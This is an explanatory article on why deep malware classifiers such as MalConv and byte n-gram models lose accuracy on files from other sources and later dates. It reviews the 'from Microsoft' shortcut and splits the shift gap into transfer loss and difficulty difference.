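# Generalisation gaps in deep malware classifiers: testing on files from other sources and later dates

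## How malware detectors are trained and tested

Malware is software written to harm the people whose machines run it, and a malware detector is a program that separates it from goodware (benign software). Older detectors relied on signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small group of known files. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) points out that signatures usually miss new malware, even when it works just like the old, and that millions of new samples turn up every day. A learned detector replaces the rules with a statistical model. Engineers collect many files, label each one as malware or goodware, and adjust the model's parameters until it gives high scores to malware and low scores to goodware. The detector then flags any file that scores above a chosen threshold.

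Researchers test the model on labelled files held back from training. Files collected in the same way and period as the training files make up a source test set. Files from another collection, another computing environment or a later period make up a shifted test set, on which detectors usually do worse. The drop in a model's score from the source test set to the shifted one is the shift gap. Its size depends on the model, the information the model receives from each file, who labelled the files and which score is used.

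### What is inside the files

Windows programs come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. Anderson and Roth (2018) describe its layout in *EMBER*, which introduces an open dataset of features from 1.1 million such files. Headers at the front give the type of machine, the version of the linker that built the file, the size of the code and the address where execution starts. Sections follow: code is usually in one called .text, data in .data or .rdata, and icons and menus in a resources section. An import table lists the functions the program uses from Windows libraries, which gives a rough idea of what it can do. Many malware authors also pack their programs, compressing or encrypting most of the file so that it unpacks itself at run time. This hides the code from anyone who reads the file without running it. Many legitimate developers also pack their programs, so packing alone is weak evidence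 that a file is malicious.

An Android app is packaged as an APK, which is a ZIP archive. Android Developers' *Reduce your app size* lists the usual contents: compiled code in a file called classes.dex, images and other resources, native code for particular processors, and signature files. Only the manifest, AndroidManifest.xml, is mandatory. According to Android Developers' *Application fundamentals*, the manifest declares the app's components (its screens and background services, for example), the permissions the app requires, such as internet access, and the hardware it uses. The manifest can also list the intents (messages from the system and other apps) that each component responds to.

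Features are the measurements that a model takes as input. Static features come from reading a file without running it, and everything described so far can supply them. Dynamic features come from running the program and recording its behaviour, such as its API calls (requests to the operating system), the files it opens and the servers it contacts. Researchers normally run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment built for watching programs. The record of one run is called a trace.

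Packing is less of an obstacle for detectors that use behaviour traces, since packed code has to unpack itself before it can do anything. But some malware checks for a sandbox and behaves harmlessly when it finds one. Traces of the same malicious program from different machines also often have little overlap, as Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*.

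### Three kinds of deep detector

A deep network is a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another through weighted sums and a simple non-linear function, and training sets the weights. Deep malware detectors differ mostly in the input to the first layer.

MalConv, the network that Raff and colleagues built, takes the raw bytes of the whole file as input. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, but values that are close numerically do not necessarily have similar meanings, because the same value may be a letter, part of an instruction or a pixel in an icon. The first layer is therefore an embedding, a table that replaces each byte value with a short list of learned numbers. The next layer is a convolution with 128 filters. Each filter is a learned pattern 500 bytes wide that moves along the file in steps of 500 bytes, so a file of one million bytes gives 2,000 windows.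 The convolution is gated, meaning that a second set of filters computes a factor between 0 and 1 for each window, which multiplies the first set's output. Global max-pooling then keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file. This leaves 128 numbers regardless of the file's length, and a few ordinary layers turn them into a score.

Max-pooling suits PE files because it makes a pattern count equally wherever it appears, and a programmer can rearrange most of a PE file without changing what the program does. It also helps detect malware hidden inside an otherwise normal program, where a telltale fragment may occur only once and averaging over the file would dilute it. However, max-pooling will probably make the network miss relations between distant parts of the file. Raff and colleagues used very wide filters partly because storing the first layer's output for two million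 bytes exhausts a graphics processor's memory. They also tried deeper networks with narrower filters, up to 13 layers, but these performed worse.

A second design leaves the reading of the file to ordinary code and gives the network a fixed list of numbers. Anderson and Roth extract eight groups of features:

- general facts about the file
- header fields
- imported functions
- exported functions
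- properties of the sections
- a count of each byte value
- a joint count of byte values and local entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look)
- statistics on the readable text

One record in Anderson and Roth's paper describes a file of 33,334 bytes with 41 imported functions and no digital signature. Quantities like these go into the vector directly. Names are encoded with the hashing trick, in which a hash function assigns each string, such as kernel32.dll:CreateFileMappingA, to one of 1,024 slots. Any number of names then fits into a fixed length, though there are occasional collisions, where different names share a slot. The first version of the vector had 2,351 numbers. The second, released with the 2018 edition of the dataset, has 2,381, and *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) has since extended it to 2,568. Anderson and Roth's baseline was a set of decision trees, but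 a multilayer network can take the same vector.

The Android counterpart is DREBIN (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, *Drebin*, 2014), which extracts eight sets of strings from each app. Four sets come from the manifest (hardware, requested permissions, component names and intents) and four from the code (restricted API calls, permissions actually used, suspicious API calls and network addresses). Each distinct string in the collection of apps becomes one yes/no feature, about 545,000 in all, and an app's vector holds a 1 for each string the app contains and a 0 elsewhere. An app that sends text messages to premium numbers would have a 1 for the permission SEND_SMS and another for the telephony hardware.

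The original DREBIN model was a linear support vector machine, not a deep network. It adds the learned weights of the features present and compares the sum with a threshold, which makes it easy to inspect. For a trojan called GoldDream, the feature with the second-largest weight was the address of a single server, lebar.gicp.net. A feature that specific is very useful for detection until the malware's operators change servers.

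Sequence models process execution traces much as language models process text. *Nebula* (Trizna, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) takes a sandbox report as input. A filter keeps the API calls with their arguments and return codes, the file operations, the network connections and the accesses to the registry (the Windows settings database). Placeholders then replace values that are nearly unique to one run, so a public IP address becomes a marker meaning "public address". These steps keep the vocabulary smaller. Unfiltered reports contained close to 8 million distinct tokens, and filtering reduced that to about 2.5 million. The cleaned report is split into tokens, each token becomes a vector that also encodes its position, and a transformer layer uses self-attention to weigh every token against every other. A final classifier produces the score. Earlier models took narrower input. One that Trizna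 and colleagues used for comparison keeps only the names of API calls, with a vocabulary of 600.

### Where the labels come from

A million files are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers send the files, or their hashes, to VirusTotal, an online service that runs about 70 antivirus products on each file. They then label a file as malicious if the number of products that flag it reaches a threshold, though there is no agreed value for that threshold.

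| Dataset | Goodware | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Arp and colleagues) | at most 1 of 10 chosen products detects the file | at least 2 of the 10 |
| EMBER, first release (Anderson and Roth) | no detections | more than 40 |
| Windows traces (Kaya and colleagues) | 5 or fewer | more than 5 |
| EMBER2024 (Joyce and colleagues) | none, after a rescan at least 30 days later | 5 or more products with no known ties |

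The labelling rule affects how hard the test is. Requiring more than 40 detections excludes every file on which the antivirus products seriously disagree, and Anderson and Roth themselves call the resulting dataset relatively easy. If a source test set and a shifted test set are labelled by different rules, some of the gap in a detector's performance between them may come from the labelling.

Antivirus products also change their verdicts over time. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had 65 products rescan 14,423 files every day for over a year. More than half of the verdict changes were quickly reversed, typically the next day. Some products also tend to vote together, so five detections can amount to fewer than five independent opinions. The EMBER2024 rule leaves out products with known ties for this reason. Yet 50 of the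 115 papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed used a single detection as enough to label a file malware, and 104 used only one snapshot of the votes. In their tests on files of known status, a threshold between 2 and 15 detections worked reasonably well as long as the goodware was not obfuscated (deliberately scrambled to resist analysis).

Antivirus products also name the malware they detect, and researchers use these names to group malicious files into families, whose members are judged to share code or origin. The largest family in DREBIN is FakeInstaller, with 925 of the 5,560 malicious apps. Its members hide inside copies of popular apps and send expensive text messages during installation. Family sizes are very uneven. Joyce and colleagues counted 6,787 families in EMBER2024, and 12 of them contain 34% of the malicious files.

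Families matter for testing because their members are often near-copies. When Arp and colleagues removed a whole family from the training data, their system detected it poorly. Putting back ten samples from the family raised the average detection rate by more than 25 percent. A random split between training and test files puts members of most families in both sets, so a good score mainly reflects how well the detector finds new members of known families.

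### How to read the scores

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign files, a detector catches 900 of the malicious files and wrongly flags 90 of the benign ones. Its true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is 90% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 1%. Its accuracy is 98.1%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a detector that labelled every file benign would score 90%. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of malicious and benign files that a detector classifies correctly. It is 94.5% for the first detector and 50% for the second.

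F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct (900 of 990, or 91%). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives about 0.90 in this case. F1 changes with the share of malware in the test set, even if the detector flags the same fraction of malicious files and the same fraction of benign files.

AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. A detector with an excellent AUC can still perform poorly in practice, because anyone who deploys it has to keep false alarms rare and so can flag only the highest-scoring files. The fourth measure is therefore TPR at a fixed FPR. Anderson and Roth's tree model had an AUC above 99.9%, and it caught 98.2% of malware at a 1% FPR and about 93%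 at 0.1%.

Researchers often set the threshold on the shifted test set itself, as Kaya and colleagues do for their 1% FPR. A vendor has to fix the threshold in advance, and on unfamiliar goodware that threshold may produce many more false alarms than planned. Balanced accuracy and F1 at the old threshold reflect these extra false alarms, but AUC and TPR at a threshold re-fitted to the target FPR do not.

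### Two gaps with one name

"Generalisation gap" has two meanings, which call for different remedies. In machine learning generally, it is the training score minus the score on held-out files from the same source. This gap reflects ordinary overfitting, in which the model memorises details of individual training files. Raff and colleagues encountered it when they trained networks on random pieces of files, 500 to 10,000 bytes long. Each piece inherited its file's label, but most pieces held code that any program might contain, so the networks could fit the labels only by memorising. Accuracy reached 95% in training but was between 65% and 80% on test files.

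The shift gap is the source test score minus the score on the shifted test set. A model can have almost no ordinary overfitting and still show a large shift gap. If all the goodware in a collection comes from one company, for example, signs of that company's authorship predict the label equally well in the training files and the held-out files. Testing inside the collection cannot expose the problem, and more data of the same kind will not fix it. A feature that predicts the label only because of how the data was collected is called a shortcut. Raff and colleagues describe a real case in which models learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign".

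### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a file's features, x, while the relation between those features and the file's label, P(y|x), stays the same. Tran, Said and colleagues (2025) built a test of it in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*. Their training data contain adware of a strain called Airpush, and the shifted test set contains adware of another strain, StartApp. Apps from the two strains have different features, but the correct label for any given app has not changed.

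Label shift is a change in the share of each class, P(y), while the distribution of files within each class stays the same. Malware makes up 52% of one of Raff and colleagues' two Windows test sets and 67% of the other, though the sets also differ in other ways. Pure label shift does not change TPR or FPR at a given threshold, since each is computed within a single class. Balanced accuracy therefore does not change either, which is why Raff and colleagues chose it to compare the two sets.

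Concept drift is change over time that makes a trained detector out of date. Strictly, the term means a change in P(y|x), as when a permission that once marked malware becomes common in ordinary apps. Malware researchers mostly use it more broadly, to include changes in the files as well. For example, the EMBER2024 test set, which covers the 12 weeks after the 52-week training period, contains at least ten files from each of 75 families that are absent from the training data. Goodware also drifts because developers change their tools and libraries, though unlike malware authors, they seldom do so to escape detection.

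Real test sets usually combine several kinds of shift. In files from another source and a later year, the mix of programs, the share of malware and the meaning of some features can all change together, so researchers cannot tell from a single performance gap how much each change contributed.

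## The two-source test and the reading of its gap as overfitting

Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016) found the "from Microsoft" shortcut while studying why byte n-grams worked so well in malware detection. Byte n-grams are runs of n consecutive bytes, which many early detectors used as features. Earlier papers reported accuracies of 95% or better. In *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, the group's first models also scored well in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of a collection and tests on the rest, but they did badly on new files. Raff and colleagues suspected the collection and asked an antivirus company for better data. They kept the two collections apart, trained each model on one, and tested it on both.

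### Group A and Group B

Group A uses the same kinds of sources as most academic work at the time. Its malware comes from VirusShare, a public archive supplied by volunteers, and its goodware comes almost entirely from installations of Microsoft Windows. Goodware is harder to gather than malware, but a Windows installation supplies thousands of harmless programs at once. The training goodware comes from Windows XP, 7 and 10, and the test goodware from Windows 8, so the two sets share no version of Windows. The training files also include 1,195 programs from a freeware site and from Cygwin and MinGW, two sets of Unix-style tools for Windows.

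Group B is the company's data, a random sample from a larger stock of files meant to represent what is on ordinary desktop computers, leaving out Microsoft's own programs. The company delivered it in two batches. The smaller first batch became the test set, and the second became the training set. Another public archive, Open Malware, supplied malicious files for testing only.

| Set | Goodware | Malware |
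|---|---|---|
| Group A, training | 269,431 | 175,875 |
| Group A, test | 21,854 | 43,967 |
| Group B, training | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Group B, test | 37,349 | 40,000 |
| Open Malware, test only | none | 81,733 |

### A detector of Microsoft software

An n-gram feature is 1 if the file contains a particular run of bytes and 0 if it does not. The training files of Group B contain about 36 billion different 6-grams, most of which occur only once. Raff and colleagues kept the 200,000 that occur in the most files and trained a logistic regression on them. This model adds up a learned weight for each feature present and turns the sum into a probability. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

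½‖w‖₁ + ¼‖w‖₂² + C · Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ))

where xᵢ is the feature vector of file i and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its class. The sum measures error on the training files. The other two terms are a penalty on large weights, and the absolute values in ‖w‖₁ push most weights to exactly zero, so the model selects its own features. The constant C sets the balance: a small C means a strong penalty. This mixed penalty is known as Elastic-Net, and a version with only the absolute values as Lasso. For comparison, the group also rebuilt an older and much-copied method by Kolter and Maloof, which gives a few hundred selected n-grams to boosted decision trees.

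The table shows balanced accuracy for 6-grams, in percent. Open Malware has no goodware, so its column shows recall instead and is not used to calculate the shift gap.

| Model | Trained on | Group A test | Group B test | Open Malware | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | A | 99.7 | 68.1 | 96.9 | +31.6 |
| Elastic-Net | A | 99.6 | 68.1 | 97.2 | +31.5 |
| Boosted trees | A | 99.1 | 62.0 | 96.2 | +37.1 |
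| Lasso | B | 87.3 | 94.5 | 81.1 | +7.2 |
| Elastic-Net | B | 87.0 | 92.5 | 81.2 | +5.5 |
| Boosted trees | B | 72.8 | 85.5 | 49.5 | +12.7 |

Models trained on Group A are almost perfect on Group A but poor on Group B because of the features they selected. Under the strongest penalty, the Lasso model trained on Group A kept sixteen 6-grams, and eight of them are pieces of the text "Microsoft Corporation". Windows programs store this text with a zero byte after each letter, so a 6-gram covers three letters, such as "Cor", "orp" or "rpo". Most programs that come with Windows contain this text, so in Group A it is an excellent sign of goodware, and the model ends up detecting whether a file is from Microsoft.

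The errors fit this explanation. The model flagged 39% of the Cygwin and MinGW programs and 43% of the freeware as malware, although all of these were labelled as goodware in its training data. A model normally does best on files it has trained on, but these programs were only 0.4% of the training goodware, so misclassifying many of them added very little to the training loss.

The 97% recall on Open Malware does not show that the model generalises, because the set contains only malware, and a model that labelled every file without Microsoft's name as malicious would score just as well. Such a model would misclassify the non-Microsoft goodware in Group B. If the Elastic-Net model also caught 97% of the malware in Group B, its balanced accuracy of 68.1% there would mean that it flagged about 61% of the goodware.

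The problem also affects models that use neither n-grams nor readable text. In *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas (2017) trained two kinds of tree model on 115 header fields from the Group A files, mostly sizes, offsets and flags. Accuracy was 99.1% and 99.5% on Group A but 69.9% and 71.5% on Group B. AUC fell from 99.9% to about 72% or 73%, which means the models were much worse at ranking malware above benign files, and changing the threshold could not fix that. Presumably programs built by one company also have similar headers.

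*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) reports that almost all the papers it cites took their goodware from Windows in this way. The main exceptions came from companies with private data. The survey also cites a separate 2016 report of the shortcut by Seymour. The published accuracies of detectors trained on such goodware are therefore weak evidence of how well they would work on software from other publishers, though some of the detectors may still have been useful.

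### The regularisation path

Raff and colleagues had a second line of evidence, which requires only one collection. They trained the same model with 300 values of C, starting close to the point where the penalty sets every weight to zero and relaxing it by a factor of 100,000. This series of models, called the regularisation path, shows how many features the model needs to reach a given accuracy.

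On Group A, Lasso reached 91% in cross-validation with an average of ten 6-grams, and Elastic-Net reached 94% with about 40. On Group B, Lasso reached 71% with four features and Elastic-Net reached 72% with 40. The Group A models levelled off above 99% with 2,000 features, while the Group B models needed about 10,000 to level off at 95%. Ten six-byte strings could easily separate hundreds of thousands of programs this well through a shortcut, but it would be very surprising if they did so by describing what the programs do.

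Other oddities in the path are harder to interpret. Features entered the model in large groups instead of a few at a time, clearly on Group A and to some extent on Group B. The penalty also had to be far stronger than usual: the weakest setting tried was close to the strongest that other researchers had considered for such models. Raff and colleagues took both as signs of overfitting. But they also suggested that the large groups could arise simply because neighbouring n-grams often come from the same longer string and so tend to appear and disappear together.

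The comparison of 4-grams with 6-grams is more direct. In cross-validation on Group B, 4-grams scored 97.4% and 6-grams 95.6%, but on the Group B test set, with Lasso, 4-grams scored 90.6% and 6-grams 94.5%. The shorter features fitted the training batch more closely and generalised less well, even to another batch from the same company.

### How much of the Group B gap is overfitting?

The linear models trained on Group B lose between 5.5 and 7.2 points on Group A, much less than the loss in the other direction. Raff and colleagues still read this as overfitting and give a plausible mechanism. An n-gram has to match exactly, so changing one byte removes the feature, and strings common in one company's files may be rare elsewhere.

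But the two groups also contain different malware. Raff and colleagues ran ClamAV, an antivirus program, over all the malicious files. Of the files it recognised, adware made up about 48% in the Group B training set and under 2% in Group A. A detector trained on Group B may do worse on Group A simply because its training set had fewer examples of the kinds of malware found there. The Group B test set also differs from the training set, with adware at about 24%, so even the score on files from the same source reflects some change in the mix. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the different mix may account for part of the loss, but say that measuring how much was beyond the study's scope.

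Wrong labels are a less likely cause. ClamAV flagged 0.4% of the Group B training goodware and 1.4% of the test goodware. A VirusTotal check on a sample of the disputed files led to an estimate that at most about 0.9% of the test goodware was really malware, too little to change test accuracy by a full percentage point.

In 2018 Bagga, Di Troia and Stamp, in *On the Effectiveness of Generic Malware Models*, objected to the conclusion about n-grams. They argued that the weak results came from using one model to cover extremely diverse malware, and that any feature would have suffered. They trained detectors on one malware family at a time, then on every combination of two, and so on up to all eight families. With pairs of bytes as features, the average balanced accuracy of a support vector machine fell from 93% for single families to 73% for all eight together. A random forest's accuracy fell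 less, to 88%. They also pointed out that nobody outside the project could check the earlier results, because the company was unnamed and its files were private.

The point about checking is fair, and the ClamAV counts only partly resolve it. The point about diversity is weaker. Group A has a wider range of malware types than Group B, yet models trained and tested on Group A score 99.6%. N-grams could still separate the classes because the goodware was so uniform. Bagga and colleagues' models also used at most 20 n-grams each, which is few for describing eight families. Their goodware was 300 files from the system folder of a fresh Windows XP installation, so their models could also have used the Microsoft shortcut.

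### MalConv and the smallest-difference rule

Raff and colleagues reused both collections to test MalConv, their network for raw bytes, but trained it only on Group B because training on Group A had already proved useless on other software. The Group B test set therefore served as the source test set, and the Group A test set, without Open Malware, as the shifted one. They considered the Group A result more interesting because those files share fewer collection biases with the training data.

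They also proposed reading a wide gap between the two scores as a symptom of overfitting. They looked for the model with the smallest difference between the groups, "which would indicate a model hasn't overfit to the source distribution". By this rule, a narrow gap is also a sign that the features are useful everywhere.

The comparison included the best 6-gram Elastic-Net model trained on Group B and a network from the header study, which sees only 328 bytes from the start of the file and its PE header. It also included MalConv with and without DeCov, a regularisation method that discourages the units of a layer from duplicating each other. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015) defines it as an extra term in the training loss:

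L = ½ (‖C‖²_F − ‖diag(C)‖²₂)

Here C is the covariance matrix of the layer's outputs over a batch of files (unrelated to the constant C above). The first part sums the squares of all its entries, and the second subtracts the squares of the diagonal entries, which are the variances of single units. This leaves a penalty on every pair of units whose outputs vary together. A pair with a covariance of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss, and an uncorrelated pair adds nothing. The term needs no labels. Raff and colleagues applied it to the last hidden layer of MalConv and found it the most helpful of the regularisers they tried.

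They later obtained a larger training set from the same company, with 1,000,020 benign and 1,011,766 malicious files, and retrained MalConv and the n-gram model on it. The table gives every result in percent. Each gap is the Group B score minus the Group A score, so a negative gap means the model did better on files from the other source.

| Model | Training files | Accuracy, B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy gap | AUC, B | AUC, A | AUC gap |
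|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv with DeCov | 400,000 | 89.6 | 88.1 | +1.5 | 95.8 | 98.5 | −2.7 |
| MalConv without DeCov | 400,000 | 86.6 | 83.3 | +3.3 | 94.3 | 98.4 | −4.1 |
| Byte n-grams | 400,000 | 92.5 | 87.0 | +5.5 | 97.9 | 98.4 | −0.5 |
| PE-header network | 400,000 | 83.7 | 90.8 | −7.1 | 91.4 | 97.7 | −6.3 |
| MalConv | 2 million | 90.9 | 94.0 | −3.1 | 98.2 | 98.1 | +0.1 |
| Byte n-grams | 2 million | 91.6 | 82.6 | +9.0 | 97.0 | 93.4 | +3.6 |

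### Does the rule support the conclusion?

Raff and colleagues conclude that MalConv uses features that generalise well, because it has the smallest gap between Groups A and B, and that the n-gram model has overfitted. On 400,000 files, which model has the smallest gap depends on the metric. MalConv has the smallest accuracy gap, at 1.5 points against 5.5 for the n-gram model, but the n-gram model has the smallest AUC gap, at 0.5 points against 2.7 for MalConv. The n-gram model also beats MalConv's AUC by 2.1 points on Group B and nearly matches it on Group A. The same reasoning applied to AUC would therefore identify the n-gram model as the one that had not overfitted.

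The gaps are also hard to read as overfitting because all four AUC gaps on 400,000 files are negative, meaning that every model ranked the Group A files better than files from its own source. The header study found the same for all five of its models, and Raff and colleagues explain that Group A is the easier set because nearly all its goodware comes from Microsoft. A shift gap combines any loss from changing the source with any difference in difficulty between the test sets, so an easy shifted set can hide a real loss. The smallest-difference rule also works poorly for the PE-header network, whose gap of −7.1 points is the largest in size among the models trained on 400,000 files. A model that does better on files from another source has not overfitted to its own in any ordinary sense. The network's weakness is on Group B, perhaps because 328 bytes contain too little information.

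The positive accuracy gaps need another explanation, because MalConv and the n-gram model rank the files in Group A better than those in Group B but classify them less accurately. The likely reason is the threshold, which affects accuracy but not AUC. If most scores shift up or down together on Group A, the files can stay in nearly perfect order while the old threshold falls in the wrong place.

The header study shows how large this effect can be. The network's AUC on Group A stayed high throughout training, but its accuracy there swung widely from one pass through the training data to the next. Raff and colleagues took the version with the worst Group A accuracy, 54.1%, and readjusted its output using 20 labelled files from Group A. Accuracy on the remaining files rose to 93.3%, so the features had already been good enough to classify most of them. A recurrent network on the same bytes improved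 less, from 57.5% to 75.1%, so a new threshold is not always enough.

The header network's 90.8% on Group A in the main table comes from its best pass. With its worst pass, the gap would have been large and positive instead of −7.1 points, even though the network ranked files almost equally well in both passes.

DeCov also works partly by placing the threshold better. Adding it raised MalConv's accuracy on Group A by 4.8 points but its AUC there by only 0.1, and Raff and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the threshold. On Group B, AUC rose by 1.5 points, so DeCov also seems to have improved the ranking of Group B files. It cut the accuracy gap from 3.3 to 1.5 points, but there is little sign that the network learned anything that transfers better to other sources.

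A misplaced threshold still causes failures in use, but a few labelled files from the new source may be enough to correct it. A model that has learned to recognise Microsoft files needs different training data.

### What more training data did

The two-million-file runs support the paper's conclusion much better. MalConv's gap is smaller in magnitude than the n-gram model's on both metrics: 3.1 points against 9.0 in accuracy, and 0.1 against 3.6 in AUC. The change in the n-gram model is stronger evidence than the gaps. After training on five times as much data from the company, it became worse at ranking files from elsewhere, and its AUC on Group A fell from 98.4% to 93.4%. The difficulty of Group A can't explain the drop, because the test files were the same, and neither can the choice of threshold, because AUC doesn't depend on one.

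With more training data, MalConv's accuracy on Group A rose by 5.9 points, which Raff and colleagues cite as evidence of its greater capacity to learn from more data. But its ranking of those files barely changed, with AUC slipping from 98.5% to 98.1%, so the accuracy gain probably came from a better-placed threshold. Ranking improved only on Group B, which comes from the same source as the training data. AUC there rose from 95.8% to 98.2%.

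Its accuracy gap also doubled in size, from 1.5 to 3.1 points, while accuracy rose on both test sets. Under a literal reading of the smallest-difference rule, this would count as a worse result.

Earlier results for n-grams don't show the same harm from extra data. In the 2016 study, Raff and colleagues trained one model on the 77,349 files of the Group B test set and another on the 400,000 training files. Accuracy on Group A rose from 84.4% to 87%, a small gain for five times the data. Size may not be the only cause of the later decline, because the two-million-file set was a new delivery and its mix of files may differ from the earlier one.

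The results might also change if the models were retrained. If the test files were independent, chance in their selection would account for only about 0.2 points of an accuracy gap. The variation between training runs could be much larger, but the MalConv paper gives only one result per model, with no spread. Repeating the runs would have taken a lot of computing, since training on two million files took a month on a machine with eight graphics processors. Without those repeats, a difference of 1.5 points against 5.5 is weaker evidence than the size of the test sets suggests, though a five-point fall in AUC is harder to dismiss.

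The Group A models did overfit to their source. The selected text fragments, the false alarms on training goodware and the collapse in AUC are all evidence of this. The evidence is weaker for models trained on Group B. MalConv probably depended less on its source than n-grams did once both had two million files, but the accuracy gap on 400,000 files is poor evidence for that.

### How researchers have tested raw-byte models since

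These results are dated, because the files are from 2017 or earlier and researchers have since built many other networks for raw bytes. Group B also remains private. A two-source test of such networks needs raw files from both sources, and the larger public datasets now available do not always include them. *Binary-30K* (2025) notes that EMBER2024 supplies extracted features but not the files. The first EMBER dataset also leaves out the files, because of copyright, and Raff and Nicholas point out that downloading them requires a VirusTotal subscription that smaller research groups may not be able to afford.

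Testing on a single source is still common. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) compare a new transformer for raw bytes with MalConv and another convolutional network on 30,233 test files from one public collection. The transformer reaches 98.35% accuracy, MalConv 95.71% and the other convolutional network 97.98%. These figures rank the three networks on that collection, but they can't show whether the networks rely on a shortcut that works throughout it.

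A stricter test within one collection holds back most of a malware family. *Phantomware* (2026) reports such a test of MalConv on 57 families. For each family, the network was trained on five of its members and all the other families, then tested on ten further members. It detected all ten for 34 families and missed between one and nine for the other 23. Overall, it missed 10.5% of the new variants. This test measures how well MalConv detects malware that is nearly new to it, but does not cover unfamiliar goodware, which was the main problem with Group A.

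In *EXE-Bench*, the closest recent counterpart to the two-source test, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same files and tested them on a different, later collection. They recovered about 750,000 of the original EMBER programs from VirusTotal, including 99% of the labelled malware and 87% of the goodware, and held back a random tenth as the source test set. The shifted test set was 125,921 files from the Speakeasy dataset, dated between 2019 and 2022. The three detectors in the table below kept a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. The shifted score is F1 averaged over four-month periods, weighted by the number of files in each.

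| Detector | F1, source test set | F1, later collection | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | +0.21 |
| Convolutional network imitating n-grams | 0.98 | 0.70 | +0.28 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | +0.47 |

Ponte and colleagues suggest that MalConv is probably overfitting to the data available when it was trained, much as Raff and colleagues said of n-grams nine years earlier. MalConv now has the widest gap of the three, and a network designed to imitate n-grams does better. That network learns its own patterns, so it is not the same model as the 2016 regression, but the result is evidence against any general claim that MalConv's features generalise better.

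The source, the dates and the malware all changed at once in this test, so overfitting alone may not explain the size of MalConv's drop in F1. The comparison with the decision trees is more informative, because both detectors were trained on the same programs, started with an F1 of 0.99 and were tested on the same later files. The trees' F1 was 0.26 higher on those files, so a different model and features would have avoided at least that much of MalConv's drop.

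## What the size of a gap can and cannot show

A large shift gap can mean that a detector has overfitted to its source, or only that the second test is harder. Training another model on the shifted distribution can help tell these cases apart.

### Splitting the gap in two

Let S(B→A) be the score of a model trained on files from source B and tested on files from source A. The shift gap of a model trained on B is then S(B→B) − S(B→A). Adding and subtracting S(A→A), the score of the same type of model trained and tested on A, gives

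S(B→B) − S(B→A) = [S(A→A) − S(B→A)] + [S(B→B) − S(A→A)]

The first bracket is the transfer loss, the points that the model loses on A's files because it trained on B instead of A. The second is the difficulty difference, which compares the two test sets when each gets a model trained on its own source. So

shift gap = transfer loss + difficulty difference

This is arithmetic and holds for any score. For their byte n-gram models, Raff and colleagues published all three scores used in the calculation. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent for models trained on Group B, the antivirus company's files, with Group A as the shifted test set.

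| Model | S(B→B) | S(B→A) | S(A→A) | Shift gap | Transfer loss | Difficulty difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-grams, Elastic-Net | 92.5 | 87.0 | 99.6 | 5.5 | 12.6 | −7.1 |
| 6-grams, Lasso | 94.5 | 87.3 | 99.7 | 7.2 | 12.4 | −5.2 |
| 6-grams, boosted trees | 85.5 | 72.8 | 99.1 | 12.7 | 26.3 | −13.6 |
| 4-grams, Elastic-Net | 89.7 | 84.7 | 99.6 | 5.0 | 14.9 | −9.9 |
| 4-grams, Lasso | 90.6 | 84.9 | 99.6 | 5.7 | 14.7 | −9.0 |

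The Elastic-Net model on 6-grams has a gap of only 5.5 points, but its transfer loss is 12.6 points. The gap is smaller because Group A is the easier test by 7.1 points, which offsets more than half of the loss.

The table also shows that ranking models by their gap can put the worse one first. With either penalty, 4-grams have a smaller gap than 6-grams but do worse on both test sets, and their transfer loss is more than two points larger. Their gap is smaller only because they lose even more on Group B than on Group A.

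Training on Group A and testing on Group B reverses the sign of the difficulty difference. The Elastic-Net model's gap of 31.5 points in that direction is a transfer loss of 24.4 plus a difficulty difference of 7.1. Adding the two gaps therefore cancels the difficulty terms: 5.5 + 31.5 = 12.6 + 24.4 = 37. A researcher who reports both directions can give an average transfer loss, here 18.5 points, that does not depend on which test set is easier.

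However, the transfer loss depends on the reference model. Here that is the model trained on Group A, which scores 99.6% on that group largely by recognising Microsoft's files. A model trained on Group B could not have learned this shortcut, because the company left Microsoft's programs out of that group. If a detector without the shortcut could reach only 95% on Group A, the transfer loss would be 8 points and the difficulty difference −2.5. The loss of 12.6 points is therefore probably too high as a measure of what the Group B model failed to learn about malware.

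Transfer loss would not measure overfitting alone, even with a fair reference model, because part of the loss may come from the different mix of malware in the two groups.

### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theory offers a limit on how badly a detector can do after a shift. The best-known version is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any detector h from a class H of possible detectors (all linear models on a given set of n-grams, for example), it states that

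ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the detector's error rate on the source distribution and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the shifted one. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the two distributions differ, based on disagreements between detectors in H. Each pair of detectors has one rate of disagreement on source files and another on shifted files, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and shifted error rates that any single detector in H achieves.

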